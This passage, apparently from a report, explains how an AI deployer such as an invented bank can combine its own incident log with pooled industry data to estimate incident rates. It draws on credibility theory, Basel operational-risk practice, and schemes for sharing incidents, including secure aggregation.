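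In the third row the spread is 1.0 again, but the log contains only 40% of incidents. Correcting for this raises the bank's own rate from 0.5 to 1.25. It also reduces the bank's exposure, because 400,000 conversations with 40% detection yield as many recorded incidents as 160,000 with full detection. E therefore falls from 4 to 1.6, and Z falls to 1.6/3.1. A bank that corrected its rate but not its exposure would estimate 1.32.

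The estimate of 1.37 assumes that the pool has already corrected its rate for missed incidents. If every member also missed 60% of incidents and nobody had corrected for it, the pool's true mean would be 3.75 and the bank's estimate would be 1.93. The bank therefore needs to know the pool's detection share as well as its own.

Averaging also narrows the uncertainty, but only slightly when rates vary widely between banks. If true rates follow a gamma distribution and the pool's figures are exact, the 95% range is about 0.2 to 1.7 with the wide spread and 0.9 to 1.8 with the narrow one, compared with 0.06 to 1.8 from the bank's own log alone. With the wide spread, the shared records mainly rule out the lowest rates.

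### What a pool has to report

Calculating K requires each member's incident count and exposure. The mean rate is total incidents divided by total exposure. The spread of true rates is harder to estimate, because members' recorded rates would differ by chance even if their true rates were identical.

Suppose fifteen banks each had 400,000 conversations and their mean rate was 1.5 incidents per 100,000. Chance alone would give their recorded rates a variance of 1.5/4 = 0.375. If the recorded rates have a variance of 1.375, the remaining 1.0 is the estimated spread in the banks' true rates. If the variance is 0.465, the estimated spread is 0.09, but this estimate is unreliable because fifteen banks with identical true rates would show a variance of 0.465 or more about a quarter of the time.

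The subtraction can give a negative number, in which case Bühlmann and colleagues set the spread to zero. This makes K infinite and gives a deployer's own log no weight. A small pool could reach that result by chance, so its members should treat a spread of zero as a sign that they can't measure the spread yet. They could instead calculate their estimates with several plausible values for the spread.

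Members also have to report years without incidents. Suppose 100 small banks each expect 0.2 incidents a year. About 82 will have none, and the other 18 will have about 20 incidents between them. If only those 18 reported, the pool's average would be 1.1 incidents per bank instead of 0.2.

A public database has this problem, since a bank without a publicised incident doesn't appear in it. It also lacks exposure data. Even if an industry body estimated the total number of conversations, a reader wouldn't know each bank's share, and so couldn't get a value for S. Differences in publicity between banks would also look like differences in safety.

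### Discounting a pool that may not fit

The formula assumes that the bank is drawn from the same population as the pool's members, but often it isn't. The pool may consist mostly of larger banks, or of banks with an older model.

Medical statisticians have the same difficulty when they reuse control patients from earlier drug trials. This spares new patients from receiving a placebo, but the earlier patients may have been sicker or had different care. One solution is to count each earlier patient as a fraction of a new one. Statisticians call this a *power prior* because it raises the probability of the earlier data to a power between 0 and 1.

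With incident counts, this means multiplying the pool's incidents and exposure by the same fraction, just as the invented bank discounted its own old log after a model update. Suppose the pool has 60 incidents in 4 million conversations, and the bank has 2 in 400,000. If the bank counts the pool in full, the combined rate is 62/44, or 1.41 incidents per 100,000 conversations. If it counts the pool at a tenth, the pool adds 6 incidents in 400,000 conversations, and the combined rate is 8/8, or 1.0.

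K also discounts the pool's records, as the fraction in a power prior does. With a spread of 1.0, the pool's 40 units of exposure count as 1.5, or less than 4%. With a spread of 0.09, they count as 16.7, or 42%. The credibility formula calculates the discount from the variation among members, whereas a power prior lets the bank choose a smaller fraction when it knows that it differs from all of them.

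Discounting a biased rate reduces its influence but doesn't correct the bias. If the pool's members record only half of their incidents, the bank should first double the pool's rate, then discount it for any remaining differences.

A fixed discount also doesn't change when the bank's experience begins to contradict the pool. Trial statisticians therefore sometimes combine two assumptions, one that the earlier patients are very similar to the new ones and one that the earlier patients' results are a poor guide to the new patients' results. As new results come in, the assumption that predicted them better gets more weight.

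Suppose the invented bank gives an 80% chance to the narrow spread of 0.09 and a 20% chance to a wide one of 2.25, with gamma distributions for both. After its first year, the chance of the narrow spread falls to 68%, and the estimate is 1.10 instead of the 1.31 that the narrow spread alone would give. If the bank has ten incidents in 2 million conversations after five years, the chance of the narrow spread falls to 13%. The estimate is then 0.59, close to the bank's own rate of 0.5, while the narrow spread alone would give 0.95.

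### When to ignore outside data altogether

Under the credibility formula, outside data always keep some weight as long as the spread is finite. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains*, reach a stricter conclusion for a related problem. They consider a program that learns to classify examples, such as reviews of kitchen appliances, from a few examples of the right kind and many from another domain, such as book reviews. The program gives weight α to its errors on the first kind and 1 − α to its errors on the second. In simplified form, they prove that with high probability its error on the first kind exceeds the best achievable error by at most

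C × √(α²/n + (1 − α)²/N) + 2 × (1 − α) × A

Here n is the number of examples from the right domain, N is the number from outside it, C grows with the complexity of the classifier, and A measures how far apart the domains are. Adding outside data can reduce the first term, which is the error from having too few examples, but not the second, which is the penalty for learning from the wrong domain.

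Once the number of examples from the deployer's own domain, n, reaches (C/2A)², the bound is lowest at α = 1, which means ignoring the outside data even if it contains millions of examples. When n is smaller, giving some weight to the outside data lowers the bound. If the domains are identical, A is zero and every example should count equally.

A has two main parts. The first is how easily a program can tell examples from the two domains apart, which researchers can estimate without knowing the correct answers. A bank could use this to test whether its customers' questions differ from those at another bank. The second is how badly the best single classifier would do on both domains together. This part is large if the same question has different correct answers at the two banks, for instance because their loan terms differ. Measuring it requires checked answers from both banks.

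The theorem concerns classifiers, but similar reasoning applies roughly to incident rates. If the bank's true rate is about 1 per 100,000, the typical chance error in its own estimate after 400,000 conversations is √(1/4), or 0.5 per 100,000. A bank that wants protection against the worst case should ignore a large pool if the pool's rate could differ from the bank's true rate by more than 0.5. If the bank is confident that the difference is at most 0.25, it should prefer the pool until it has had 1.6 million conversations, which takes four years.

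This rule is stricter than the credibility formula because it guards against the largest possible gap between the bank and the pool, while the formula averages over gaps in both directions. The formula suits a pool whose members differ in ordinary ways, but the stricter rule is better when the bank suspects a bias in the pool that it can't measure. The rule can be too cautious, since the actual error may be much smaller than the largest error it allows for.

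### Three attempts by banks

Banks have already tried to combine internal and external records on a large scale, because their supervisors required it. Basel II, a 2004 international agreement on bank capital, required banks to hold capital against *operational risk*, the risk of loss from failed processes, people or systems or from external events. The invented bank's wrong advice about loan fees would fall under that definition.

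A bank could calculate this capital from its income with a fixed formula or, with its supervisor's permission, build its own model under Basel II's Advanced Measurement Approaches. According to *Loss Distribution Approach for Operational Risk Capital Modelling under Basel II* (Shevchenko and Peters, 2013), such a model had to use internal losses, relevant external losses, experts' scenarios and information about the bank's business environment and controls. Banks needed five years of internal data, or three when they first used the approach. The external data had to include the amount of each loss, its causes and the scale of the business where it happened. Public AI incident databases rarely include the amount of the loss or the scale of the business.

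Basel II did not specify how to combine the sources, and banks improvised. Shevchenko and Peters describe banks that had an expert choose the weight for each source. Other banks estimated the frequency of losses from internal data alone and their size from both sources. That division makes sense, because a bank knows its own volume of business but has had few large losses.

A deployer could also weight each source by its statistical precision. If the invented bank did this with the pool of 60 incidents, its own rate would get a weight of 0.09 and the estimate would be 1.41, the same as if it had merged the records. This method assumes that both sources estimate the same true rate without bias. Shevchenko and Peters call that assumption questionable for internal and external data. The credibility formula drops it by adding the spread to the pool's error.

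In an example by Shevchenko and Wüthrich, an expert expects a bank to have 0.5 losses a year and sees a two-in-three chance that the true rate is between 0.25 and 0.75. That opinion carries as much weight in the combined estimate as about 6.8 years of data. The estimate falls to 0.436 after one year without a loss and to 0.385 after two, whereas the bank's own record alone would have given zero both times.

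The method also limits the opposite error, which is letting one early loss inflate the estimate. Shevchenko and Wüthrich mention a bank that starts collecting data and within two years suffers a loss expected once a century. From its own record alone, the bank would estimate one such loss every two years. If earlier evidence worth 100 years of data had indicated one per century, the combined estimate would be two losses in 102 years, or one every 51 years.

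*The Quantification of Operational Risk using Internal Data, Relevant External Data* (Lambrigger, Shevchenko and Wüthrich, 2007) estimates how often a bank has losses by combining the bank's own data, industry data and an expert's opinion. In its example, the true rate is 0.6 losses a year, industry data suggest 0.5, and the bank's expert says 0.7. The paper simulates the bank's losses, and by chance the first four years have none. After those four years, the bank's own data give an estimate of zero, combining them with the industry data gives 0.32, and adding the expert's opinion gives about 0.50.

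An expert's opinion can help even when it is mistaken. With an opinion of 0.4 instead of 0.7, the formula gives 0.38 after four years, which is still closer to the truth than 0.32. But this is one simulated history, and an opinion of 0.1 would have made the estimate worse. The calculation assumes that experts form their opinions without looking at the loss record. If the invented bank's engineer bases her estimate on the same two incidents, the bank counts them twice.

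**Severity.** Bühlmann and colleagues work through an example of a bank with ten kinds of risk and ten losses above $1 million for each. They model loss sizes with a Pareto distribution, in which the chance that a loss above $1 million also exceeds $x million is x to the power −ξ. A smaller ξ means very large losses are more common.

| | First kind of risk: ξ | Chance that a loss above $1 million exceeds $10 million | Second kind of risk: ξ | Same chance |
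|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own ten losses | 2.499 | 0.32% | 1.280 | 5.2% |
| Combined with the whole bank's losses | 2.863 | 0.14% | 2.319 | 0.48% |
| Combined with industry data as well | 3.085 | 0.08% | 2.541 | 0.29% |

The second kind of risk had one loss of $9 million, which explains its high starting figure. Combining the sources cuts the estimated chance of a loss above $10 million by a factor of 18. That is sensible if the $9 million loss was bad luck, but dangerous if that part of the bank really is riskier than the rest. Ten losses of each kind are too few to tell which is true. The combined estimate gives each kind's own losses a weight of 0.45, and gives the bank's overall figure a weight of 0.78 against the industry's.

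The industry figure in this example, ξ = 5.0, is an assumption. Bühlmann and colleagues suggest that regulators would ideally calculate such figures and give them to all banks, but doubt that this was realistic at the time. Without that help, banks had to estimate the figures from commercial databases.

### Too many large losses in public data

The commercial databases had much the same weakness as AI incident databases, because some drew on news reports, court documents and securities filings. *Using Loss Data to Quantify Operational Risk* (de Fontnouvelle, DeJesus-Rueff and colleagues, 2003) examined two that covered losses above $1 million. Large losses attract more attention than small ones, so the typical loss in such a database is larger than the typical loss at a bank.

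They estimated that a $5 million loss had about a 10% chance of appearing in a database, an $86 million loss 50% and a $500 million loss 80%. At those rates, if a database contained ten losses of $5 million and eight of $500 million, there would really have been about 100 of the $5 million losses and 10 of the $500 million losses.

In the raw data, one loss in 100 exceeded $300 million. When de Fontnouvelle and colleagues corrected for unreported losses, that threshold fell to just over $20 million. A bank that fitted its model to the raw data would have held far too much capital.

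The study had no list of unreported losses to check against, so it assumed one mathematical form for the true losses and another for the chance of publicity, and fitted both to the published cases. The two databases gave nearly identical results, but both drew on similar news sources. The method also couldn't show whether reported losses varied between lines of business because the losses themselves differed or only because the chance of publicity did.

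Even after the correction, the estimated losses had a far heavier tail than Bühlmann and colleagues assumed, with a ξ of about 1.5 instead of 5.0. If their example used 1.5 and kept everything else the same, the industry data would raise the first risk's chance of a loss above $10 million from 0.14% to about 0.2% instead of lowering it to 0.08%. Whether outside data make a bank look safer or more dangerous can therefore depend on a figure that the bank can't check against its own record.

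A consortium of banks can reduce the publicity bias by collecting losses directly from its members. *Robust Estimation of Operational Risk* (Horbenko, Ruckdeschel and Bae, 2010) gives a reporting threshold of €20,000 for one such consortium and $1 million for a public database. But any threshold excludes smaller losses, and a customer's loan fee is far below both of these.

### Adjusting for a deployer's size

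Because larger banks do more business, Lambrigger and colleagues multiply each bank's rate by a measure of scale, such as its income, staff or number of transactions.

It is less clear whether each loss also grows with firm size. De Fontnouvelle and colleagues split their sample of banks at the median by assets, revenue and staff in turn, and found no significant link between size and how common very large losses were relative to smaller ones. Later research on the largest US institutions did find that they suffer extreme losses more often.

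For an AI system, whether to rescale a loss by the bank's size probably depends on the kind of harm. One customer's unexpected loan fee costs about the same at a small bank as at a large one, while a leak of the whole customer database costs more at a bank with ten times the customers. The invented bank should therefore rescale losses like the leak but not losses like the fee.

Horbenko and colleagues point out that a bank must also ask whether another bank's loss could happen to it. A bank without a trading desk learns nothing from a trading scandal elsewhere, however carefully it rescales the amount. They add that rescaling doesn't remove the influence of a few extreme cases. If a bank uses a sample of 5,000 losses to estimate the amount that only one loss in 1,000 exceeds, five freak losses are enough to make the result meaningless.

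### Why Basel III dropped the internal models

In December 2017 the Basel Committee, the body of supervisors that writes the Basel agreements, removed internal models for operational risk from the final version of Basel III. It had concluded that the models were too complex and that banks' methods differed too much for anyone to compare the results.

Basel II required enough capital to cover a year's losses with 99.9% confidence, so a bank's model had to estimate the annual total that its losses would exceed once in 1,000 years. Shevchenko and Peters calculate that even for the size of a single loss, estimating the 99.9% level directly to within 10% would take about 141,000 losses under a typical distribution. With 1,000 losses, the uncertainty would be larger than the estimate itself. For a bank with ten losses a year, estimating the 99.9% level of the annual total would take about a million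 losses, or 100,000 years of data.

No pool is that large. In 2004, 23 US banks reported about 1.5 million losses, but most were small and spread over many kinds of business. The category that would probably include wrong advice to customers accounted for 9% of the losses above $10,000 and 80% of the money lost. Banks therefore had to extrapolate far beyond their data, and the result depended on which curve they chose. They also had an interest in the choice, since regulators expected the internal models to produce lower capital requirements than the fixed formula.

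The replacement still combines a common baseline with a bank's own record, but in the same way for every bank. The baseline comes from the bank's income and size. The supervisor multiplies it by

ln(e − 1 + (L/B)^0.8)

where B is the baseline and L is 15 times the bank's average annual losses over ten years. If L equals B, the multiplier is 1. If L is twice B, it is 1.24, and a bank with no losses at all still gets 0.54. A bank's own record can thus move the result only so far, much as a credibility weight would ensure. Countries may also fix the multiplier at 1 and disregard loss histories, as the EU does.

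A deployer estimating how many incidents to expect next year needs much less from its data than banks did under Basel II. An average rate doesn't depend on events that happen once in 1,000 years, so the capital models' failure is no reason to reject credibility estimates. But the invented bank's estimate ranged from 0.77 to 1.37 depending on its assumptions, even with the same two incidents and the same pool mean. A bank using such an estimate to satisfy a regulator or an insurer could choose the assumptions that make it look better. The regulator or insurer should therefore set the spread and the detection share, or at least see them.

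### When each record should dominate

Under the credibility formula, a deployer's own log gets half the weight once the deployer has enough exposure to expect 1/c² incidents at the pool's rate, where c is the typical difference between deployers' true rates as a fraction of the mean. The invented bank would expect six incidents a year at the pool's rate.

| Typical difference between deployers | Expected incidents for equal weight | Time for the invented bank |
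|---|---|---|
| 100% of the mean | 1 | 2 months |
| 50% | 4 | 8 months |
| 20% | 25 | 4 years |
| 10% | 100 | 17 years |

To get 80% of the weight, the own log needs four times as much exposure.

A deployer's own log should dominate the estimate when a failure is common enough to pass that mark, or when other deployers differ so much that their mean is a poor guide. For the invented bank with 200 near misses, a year's log would get almost 90% of the weight even if banks' near-miss rates typically differed by only 20%. That weight is justified only if the system has not changed much since the bank collected the data and the bank has a reasonable estimate of the share of near misses it detects.

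The pool should get most of the weight when a deployer has no history, when an update has made most of its old log obsolete, or when a harm is too rare for any one member to have seen. The invented bank would expect a €500,000 loss about once in 25 years. Even if banks' rates of such losses typically differed by 100%, the bank would need 25 years of its own records before they should get half the weight. The bank can therefore rely on its own log for small failures and on the pool for large ones, provided that the pool includes exposure and years without incidents, uses the same definitions as the bank, and covers deployments with similar causes of failure.

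Sometimes neither record is enough to estimate a rate. This happens when the deployer has had few incidents and the only outside source is a public database without exposure data. It also happens when the assistant gains a new ability, such as moving money, that no comparable deployer has used for long, or when the harm depends on how many attackers will try. Changing the weight given to each record can't fix this, because an average of two unknown rates is also unknown.

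The deployer can still work with a range, as in the earlier decision about an account-takeover safeguard. If the invented bank had no pool and knew only that its detection share was between 20% and 80%, its two incidents would be compatible with anything from 0.08 to 9 incidents per 100,000 conversations. If the rate at which a safeguard pays for itself lies inside that range, narrowing the range, for instance by measuring the detection share, would help the bank more than refining the average.

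## Proposals for pooling incidents among deployers

A deployer can measure its detection share by itself, but to build a pool it needs other organisations to agree on what to count, hand over records that could embarrass them, and trust whoever holds those records. Airlines, hospitals and banks have managed this, with varying success. There are many proposals for pooling AI incidents, but most would help regulators, insurers or frontier developers more than they would help an organisation like the invented bank.

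### What members would have to report

| What the pool needs | The invented bank's entry | Without it, members can't |
|---|---|---|
| A common definition and unit | Two separate failures, each harming one customer | Compare their counts |
| Exposure, including from members with no incidents | 400,000 conversations, 20,000 of them about loans | Calculate a rate or the spread between deployers |
| System configuration | Model version, tools, filters and human checks | Pick out similar deployments |
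| Cause | The contract lookup failed and the assistant guessed | Judge whether the same failure could happen to them |
| Near misses | 200 wrong answers that the filter or staff caught | Find weaknesses before they do harm |
| Detection effort | The screen caught 20 of 50 planted errors | Correct for missing incidents |

Loose definitions give members a way to avoid reporting. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites a study of US state data breach laws. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there didn't report breaches even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. States that closed this loophole received 13.1% fewer consumer complaints about data breaches. A pool of banks could have a similar problem if members had to report only "customer losses", because a bank that refunded a fee could argue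 that its customer had lost nothing.

If AI incidents resemble medical ones, near misses would make up most of a complete pool. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. Because banks' filters differ, each report should also include which safeguard caught the error.

In their insurance report, Trout and colleagues give a list of fields, which they call preliminary, for an AI incident database. The fields include a summary, the underlying model and product version, the type of harm, the estimated loss, root causes, dates and places, and technical evidence such as tool logs and redacted transcripts. These fields would cover most of what the bank needs to judge whether another deployer's incident is relevant, but none records exposure, so the bank couldn't use the database to calculate an incident rate.

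### Who holds the records

Existing schemes in other fields differ mainly in who reports, who keeps the data and what protects the reporter.

| Scheme | Who reports | Who holds the data | Main protection | Who sees the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASRS (US aviation) | Pilots, controllers and other aviation staff | NASA | No names, and limits on punishment | Anyone |
| STEADES (airlines) | Airlines | The airlines' trade body, IATA | No names | Participating airlines |
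| ORX (bank losses) | Banks | An association that the banks own | No names | Member banks |
| Patient safety organisations (US) | Hospitals and clinicians | Specialist bodies listed by the government | A legal privilege against use in most lawsuits | Providers, mostly as advice and combined data |
| ISACs (cybersecurity) | Companies in one sector | A body that serves the sector | Confidentiality rules and some legal immunity | Members |
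| MITRE's AI Incident Sharing | Organisations with an AI incident | MITRE, a non-profit | Confidential submission, no names | A trusted community |

Proposals for pooling AI incidents are usually modeled on the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). The FAA, which regulates US aviation, handed the system to NASA, which has no power over airlines. NASA removes identifying details, and with some exceptions the FAA can't use a report to punish the person who sent it. The FAA also involved the industry in the design from the start. Wei and Heim report that ASRS has received more than two million reports since 1975 and has revealed hazards that no other source had.

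The volume of reports doesn't show what share of incidents ASRS captures. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reach the FAA's reporting systems. At least eleven systems contribute to this total. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added details to another 7% that had also come from other sources. But bird strikes are easy to recognise, so a pool of chatbot errors would probably capture a much smaller share.

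Railways copied ASRS with much less success. The Federal Railroad Administration set up a confidential scheme for reporting near misses, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 US railroad companies joined. Those 23 may account for more than 3% of railway work, since a few large companies could carry much of the traffic. Some later left because they thought the scheme ineffective. NASA's neutrality and the removal of names were evidently not enough to attract many members.

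Wei and Heim doubt that the aviation model would suit AI. Developers compete fiercely and share little about their models, the AI industry has almost no unions to help run a scheme, and general-purpose AI causes harm in many industries at once. These objections are weaker for a pool of deployers in a single industry. Banks that run customer-service assistants, for example, have similar products and customers and often the same supervisor, so their incidents would be much easier to compare than those of all AI users.

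ORX is the closest existing model for a pool of AI deployers' incidents, because its members are banks that exchange records of their own losses. But an AI pool would need a much lower reporting threshold than the €20,000 that one such consortium uses, and would also have to collect conversation counts.

US patient safety organisations show how to protect pooled records. Under a 2005 federal law, material that a hospital prepares for one is generally privileged, so a patient's lawyer can't obtain it, although the patient's ordinary medical records remain available. The privilege can make staff more willing to write down what went wrong, but they still can't record harm they didn't recognise, so a pool has the same gaps as the hospitals' own records.

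Sector information-sharing centres, known as ISACs, and MITRE's scheme suit deliberate attacks best. When one bank discovers a message that tricks assistants into handing over an account, the others need to know within hours, before anyone has calculated a rate. ISACs suit unintentional errors less well, such as a wrong answer about a fee, because there is no attacker to warn other banks about.

### The insurers' blueprint

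Trout and colleagues propose that insurers build the missing database by combining public reports with private data from policyholders in an industry-wide format. They also want governments to require disclosure of severe incidents, and they want a non-regulatory body, such as the US standards institute NIST, to consider running a voluntary, anonymous database.

Many of the 37 authors have a commercial interest in the plan. Four, including Trout, work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, and others work for insurers and brokers such as QBE, Generali and Aon. Better data would help these companies sell AI cover, which explains why Trout and colleagues design the database around pricing. They complain, for instance, that existing collections include diffuse harms to society, which are of no use to insurers because nobody can sue over them. The commercial interest doesn't make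 the proposal wrong, and researchers from universities, policy institutes, OpenAI and Anthropic also contributed. The listed authors don't necessarily endorse every claim.

Unlike journalists and volunteers, insurers know which customers had no claims. Trout and colleagues also suggest that insurers work with model providers to track how much each customer uses AI, so that premiums can depend on usage. If insurers added both kinds of information to the database, it could supply the exposure data that the list of fields omits.

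However, claims are an incomplete record of harm. The invented bank would never claim for a €200 refund. Even for large losses in cybersecurity, insurance pays only 28% of an insured company's costs in the average breach, according to the report. A pool that relied on claims would therefore contain many large cases and few small ones, like the commercial databases of bank losses.

Past insurance pools have reduced harm mainly through research into causes. Trout and colleagues cite the Closed Claims Project in anaesthesiology, which used pooled malpractice claims to improve practice and contributed to a sharp fall in deaths. Cyber insurers kept their data to themselves for years. Major carriers formed a shared data company, CyberAcuView, only in 2021, and it gives its analysis to its member insurers. If an insurance pool for AI incidents worked the same way, the invented bank would receive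 safety advice and perhaps a fairer premium, but not the other banks' records.

The US government's 2025 AI Action Plan recommended an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC) for AI, but according to Trout and colleagues, the effort appears to have stalled. Congress had repeatedly let the law that supports ISACs lapse, which created uncertainty for all of them. Trout and colleagues add that the planned centre would have covered only critical infrastructure, so it would have done little for most users of AI agents.

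In July 2026, the White House announced a related scheme, a coordination group for AI developers and providers of essential services, including banks, hospitals and energy networks. Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) describes its purpose as sharing information about software vulnerabilities that advanced AI systems find. A bank could learn about a flaw in its payment software from the group, but the group doesn't cover wrong answers from the bank's own AI assistant.

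*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranks information and incident sharing second for importance, behind a national strategy to deter attacks on AI, and sixth for cost-effectiveness. The rankings are based on consultation with more than 20 people from industry, government and research. Fourteen people scored the options at a workshop, and seven others judged how difficult each would be. The cost-effectiveness score also took into account how much work was already under way.

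The ranking records the judgement of a small group, and it concerns security, especially at frontier developers. Some authors work for companies that sell AI security services. Their disclosure statement lists several recommendations that could benefit those companies, but not incident sharing. Still, the ranking doesn't estimate how many incidents a pool would prevent, so a bank can't infer from it that joining one would be worth the cost.

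### Adding up figures that nobody sees

In the schemes above, members must trust whoever holds their records. Help Net Security's *Which cybersecurity failures cost companies the most* explains that companies often refused to share their losses even with a trusted third party, because that party could leak the data or suffer a breach. In response, MIT researchers built SCRAM (Secure Cyber Risk Aggregation and Measurement), which calculates totals across companies without revealing any company's figures.

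Suppose the invented bank had two incidents, neighbouring bank B had five, and neighbouring bank C had one. Each bank splits its count into three random-looking numbers that add up to it, keeps one, and sends one to each of the other banks.

| | Held by the invented bank | Held by B | Held by C |
|---|---|---|---|
| The invented bank splits 2 into | 40 | −63 | 25 |
| B splits 5 into | −12 | 71 | −54 |
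| C splits 1 into | 8 | 30 | −37 |
| Sum that each bank announces | 36 | 38 | −66 |

The announced sums add up to the correct total of eight, but no bank has received enough numbers to work out another's count directly. SCRAM gets the same result by having each company encrypt its figures before sending them, then adding them up in encrypted form. MIT News' *Helping companies prioritize their cybersecurity investments* explains that every company must then use its own secret key to help decrypt the total, while the individual figures stay encrypted.

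The first calculation, in 2020, covered 50 security incidents at six or seven large companies (accounts differ). The researchers identified which of nearly 200 recommended security measures had failed in each incident and how much the failures cost. Three kinds of failure each caused total losses of more than $1 million. One was the failure to block communication through unauthorised network ports, which every company said it had done. A company that looked only at its own checklist would have had no reason to doubt that defence.

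In *Mind the Gap*, Reynolds, Scheffler and colleagues later used SCRAM with 25 US companies that belonged to the same information-sharing organisation. Each company rated how fully it had adopted 22 security measures. It also submitted the number of incidents that had cost it more than $5,000 between January 2021 and June 2023, their total cost, and up to five measures that had failed in each incident. The researchers saw only sums, averages and the number of answers in each range.

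The 25 companies had four incidents, which cost $580,000 in total. That is 0.064 incidents per company per year, at an average of $145,000 each, so the expected loss per company was $9,280 a year. Each company received these figures in a spreadsheet where it could privately enter its own security ratings and compare itself with the group.

Four incidents from 25 companies give only a rough estimate of the incident rate. The exact method used for the invented bank's log gives a 95% interval of about 0.017 to 0.16 incidents per company per year, so the upper limit is more than nine times the lower one. The spreadsheet also adjusted each company's expected loss for its security. A company with security 30% below the group's average would expect to lose about 4.2 times as much as an average one. The researchers couldn't see which companies had lost money, so they assumed that the largest losses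 belonged to the companies with the weakest security and fitted a curve to that assumption. The 4.2 figure is therefore not evidence that better security reduces losses.

In *Municipal cyber risk modeling using cryptographic computing to inform cyber policymaking*, Baral, Reynolds and colleagues applied the same approach to 83 municipalities. Weitzner's 2024 slides, *Why Cyber Risk Measurement and Modeling Matters*, give the group's averages as 0.016 incidents per municipality per year and $157,688 per incident.

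Members can still draw conclusions about hidden inputs from the totals. In the three-bank example, the invented bank and B could subtract their own counts from eight and learn that C had one incident. The 25-company study has the same weakness. Three companies had all the losses: two lost between $50,000 and $500,000 each, and one lost between $5,000 and $50,000. If one of the first two had lost $100,000, it could have worked out that the other had lost between $430,000 and $475,000, though not which company it was. Reynolds and colleagues used similar subtraction to estimate the largest loss at about $450,000.

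*Advancing SCRAM*, Magrefty's 2024 MIT thesis, shows more generally that SCRAM's results can reveal sensitive information about individual members. For small groups, it proposes either having members randomise some of their answers before submitting them or replacing similar values with a summary of their cluster. Both methods protect members by making the results less exact, and results from a pool of four incidents are already imprecise.

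A pool of AI deployers could use this method to calculate more than the totals SCRAM published. The pool needs both the mean rate and the spread between deployers to calculate a credibility weight. Suppose each of the fifteen banks in the earlier example encrypts its number of incidents and the square of that number. The totals are 90 and 848. From these totals, without seeing any single bank's count, the pool can calculate that the counts have a variance of 22, of which chance explains 6. The remaining 16 corresponds to the spread of 1.0 in the earlier calculation.

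However, secure addition can't find new kinds of failure. Members of SCRAM chose from a fixed list of measures that might have failed. If banks did the same and "the lookup failed and the assistant guessed" wasn't on the list, incidents with that cause would be counted only as "wrong answer". Banks would still need to exchange written accounts of their incidents, which would require a trusted holder and legal protection.

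### Does every member gain?

Trout and colleagues argue that nearly all insurers would be better off with a shared database than with private ones. The case sounds even easier to make for deployers, since each would submit a handful of records and get everyone else's, but the benefit comes only from reading the others' records. A bank that can already read other banks' records gains nothing more by submitting its own, because it knows what they contain.

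Suppose the pool's records save each of the fifteen banks €30,000 a year, and reporting costs each one €10,000. A bank then gains €20,000 if it reports and €30,000 if it only reads. If every bank only reads, the pool will be empty. The usual remedy is to give access only to contributors, so that a bank chooses between gaining €20,000 and gaining nothing. Gekker and colleagues suggest this along with membership fees.

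The rule works only once the pool contains something useful. Vumetric's *Which cybersecurity failures cost companies the most* (2020) reports that many of the companies SCRAM's creators approached were interested but wanted to see the first results before they contributed. A founding group therefore has to accept getting little back at first, or someone else has to fund the start.

Members could also underreport their incidents. If five of the fifteen banks always reported zero, and all fifteen had similar numbers of incidents, the pool's rate would fall by a third. Encryption makes this harder to catch because nobody can inspect a suspicious figure. SCRAM checks that a submission has the right form, but the researchers can't clean the data afterwards. An AI pool could have an auditor compare a sample of members' submissions with their internal logs before encryption.

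Large deployers have a different reason to stay out. If a bank with 20 million conversations a year joined fourteen banks with 400,000 each, it would supply 78% of the pool's exposure. Under the wide spread between deployers assumed earlier, the large bank's estimate should give more than 99% of the weight to its own rate, so the pool's rate would hardly change the estimate. The bank might still want to hear about rare failures and new attacks. If that isn't enough reason to join, the smaller banks could pay more of the costs, since they benefit more.

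Fear of lawsuits and bad publicity is probably the most serious obstacle. Wei and Heim list legal uncertainty and fear of liability among the main reasons why people and companies don't report. In one survey they cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report if courts couldn't obtain the reports. Physicians may not act as they said, though, and some people fear exposure even in anonymous systems. The same fear can also damage members' own logs. Wei and Heim warn that companies may keep fewer records if they expect a court to read them, and the invented bank would then lose detail it needs for its own investigations.

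Removing names helps, but a well-publicised failure is easy to recognise without them. Legal privilege offers stronger protection, and only legislators can grant it. Weitzner proposes protecting companies from liability if they have set aside enough resources to cover the losses predicted from the pooled data. This would give companies a good reason to join the pool. However, courts would be relying on averages like those from the 25 companies, whose incident rate is uncertain by a factor of nine.

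Insurers may not be neutral either. Trout and colleagues acknowledge evidence that insurers have sometimes helped customers hide damaging information to avoid lawsuits. They conclude that developers won't share near misses that could hurt their reputations under voluntary schemes, and that some disclosure has to be compulsory.

Antitrust law is less of an obstacle to pooling than companies may fear, although this depends on who runs the pool. In the United States, the McCarran-Ferguson Act lets insurers pool claims data, so Trout and colleagues attribute the lack of sharing to competition between insurers rather than to the law. That exemption wouldn't cover a pool run by banks. Gekker and colleagues include antitrust among the legal barriers still to be resolved, and suggest rules that keep safety information separate from commercial coordination. Banks could reduce the antitrust risk by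 having an independent body collect data on incidents and exposure, but not on prices, product plans or anything else on which they compete.

Reporting takes time, and companies may already have to report to several authorities. Wei and Heim note that in US cybersecurity alone, 22 federal agencies have at least 45 reporting requirements. Writing up the hypothetical bank's 200 near misses at fifteen minutes each would take 50 hours a year. Trout and colleagues point out that language models can now convert free text into standard fields, which would save much of that time. The bank could also report its two incidents in full and submit only counts for near misses, with a written account of any new kind of near miss.

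Some reviewers of the insurance report suggest reducing the burden by having a dedicated AI system record only general categories of failure and leaving industry-specific details to existing systems. That would suit a database for the whole economy, but it would remove much of the value for the invented bank, which couldn't learn from a category such as "tool error" that the contract lookup rejects requests at busy times.

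The last objection is that incident data give a company an edge over its competitors. Trout and colleagues reply that AI changes so quickly that the data lose their value within months, so companies gain little by hoarding them. They add that figures such as how often a model invents facts are less sensitive than details of security breaches, because they are less useful to attackers. Both points seem right, but the first also weakens the case for pooling, since shared data go out of date just as fast.

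A pool can still be worthwhile in a fast-moving field, because many members reporting at once can gather data that one deployer would need years to collect. This advantage depends on publishing quickly, since results published a year late would describe systems that many members no longer use.

### What reforms would return to a deployer

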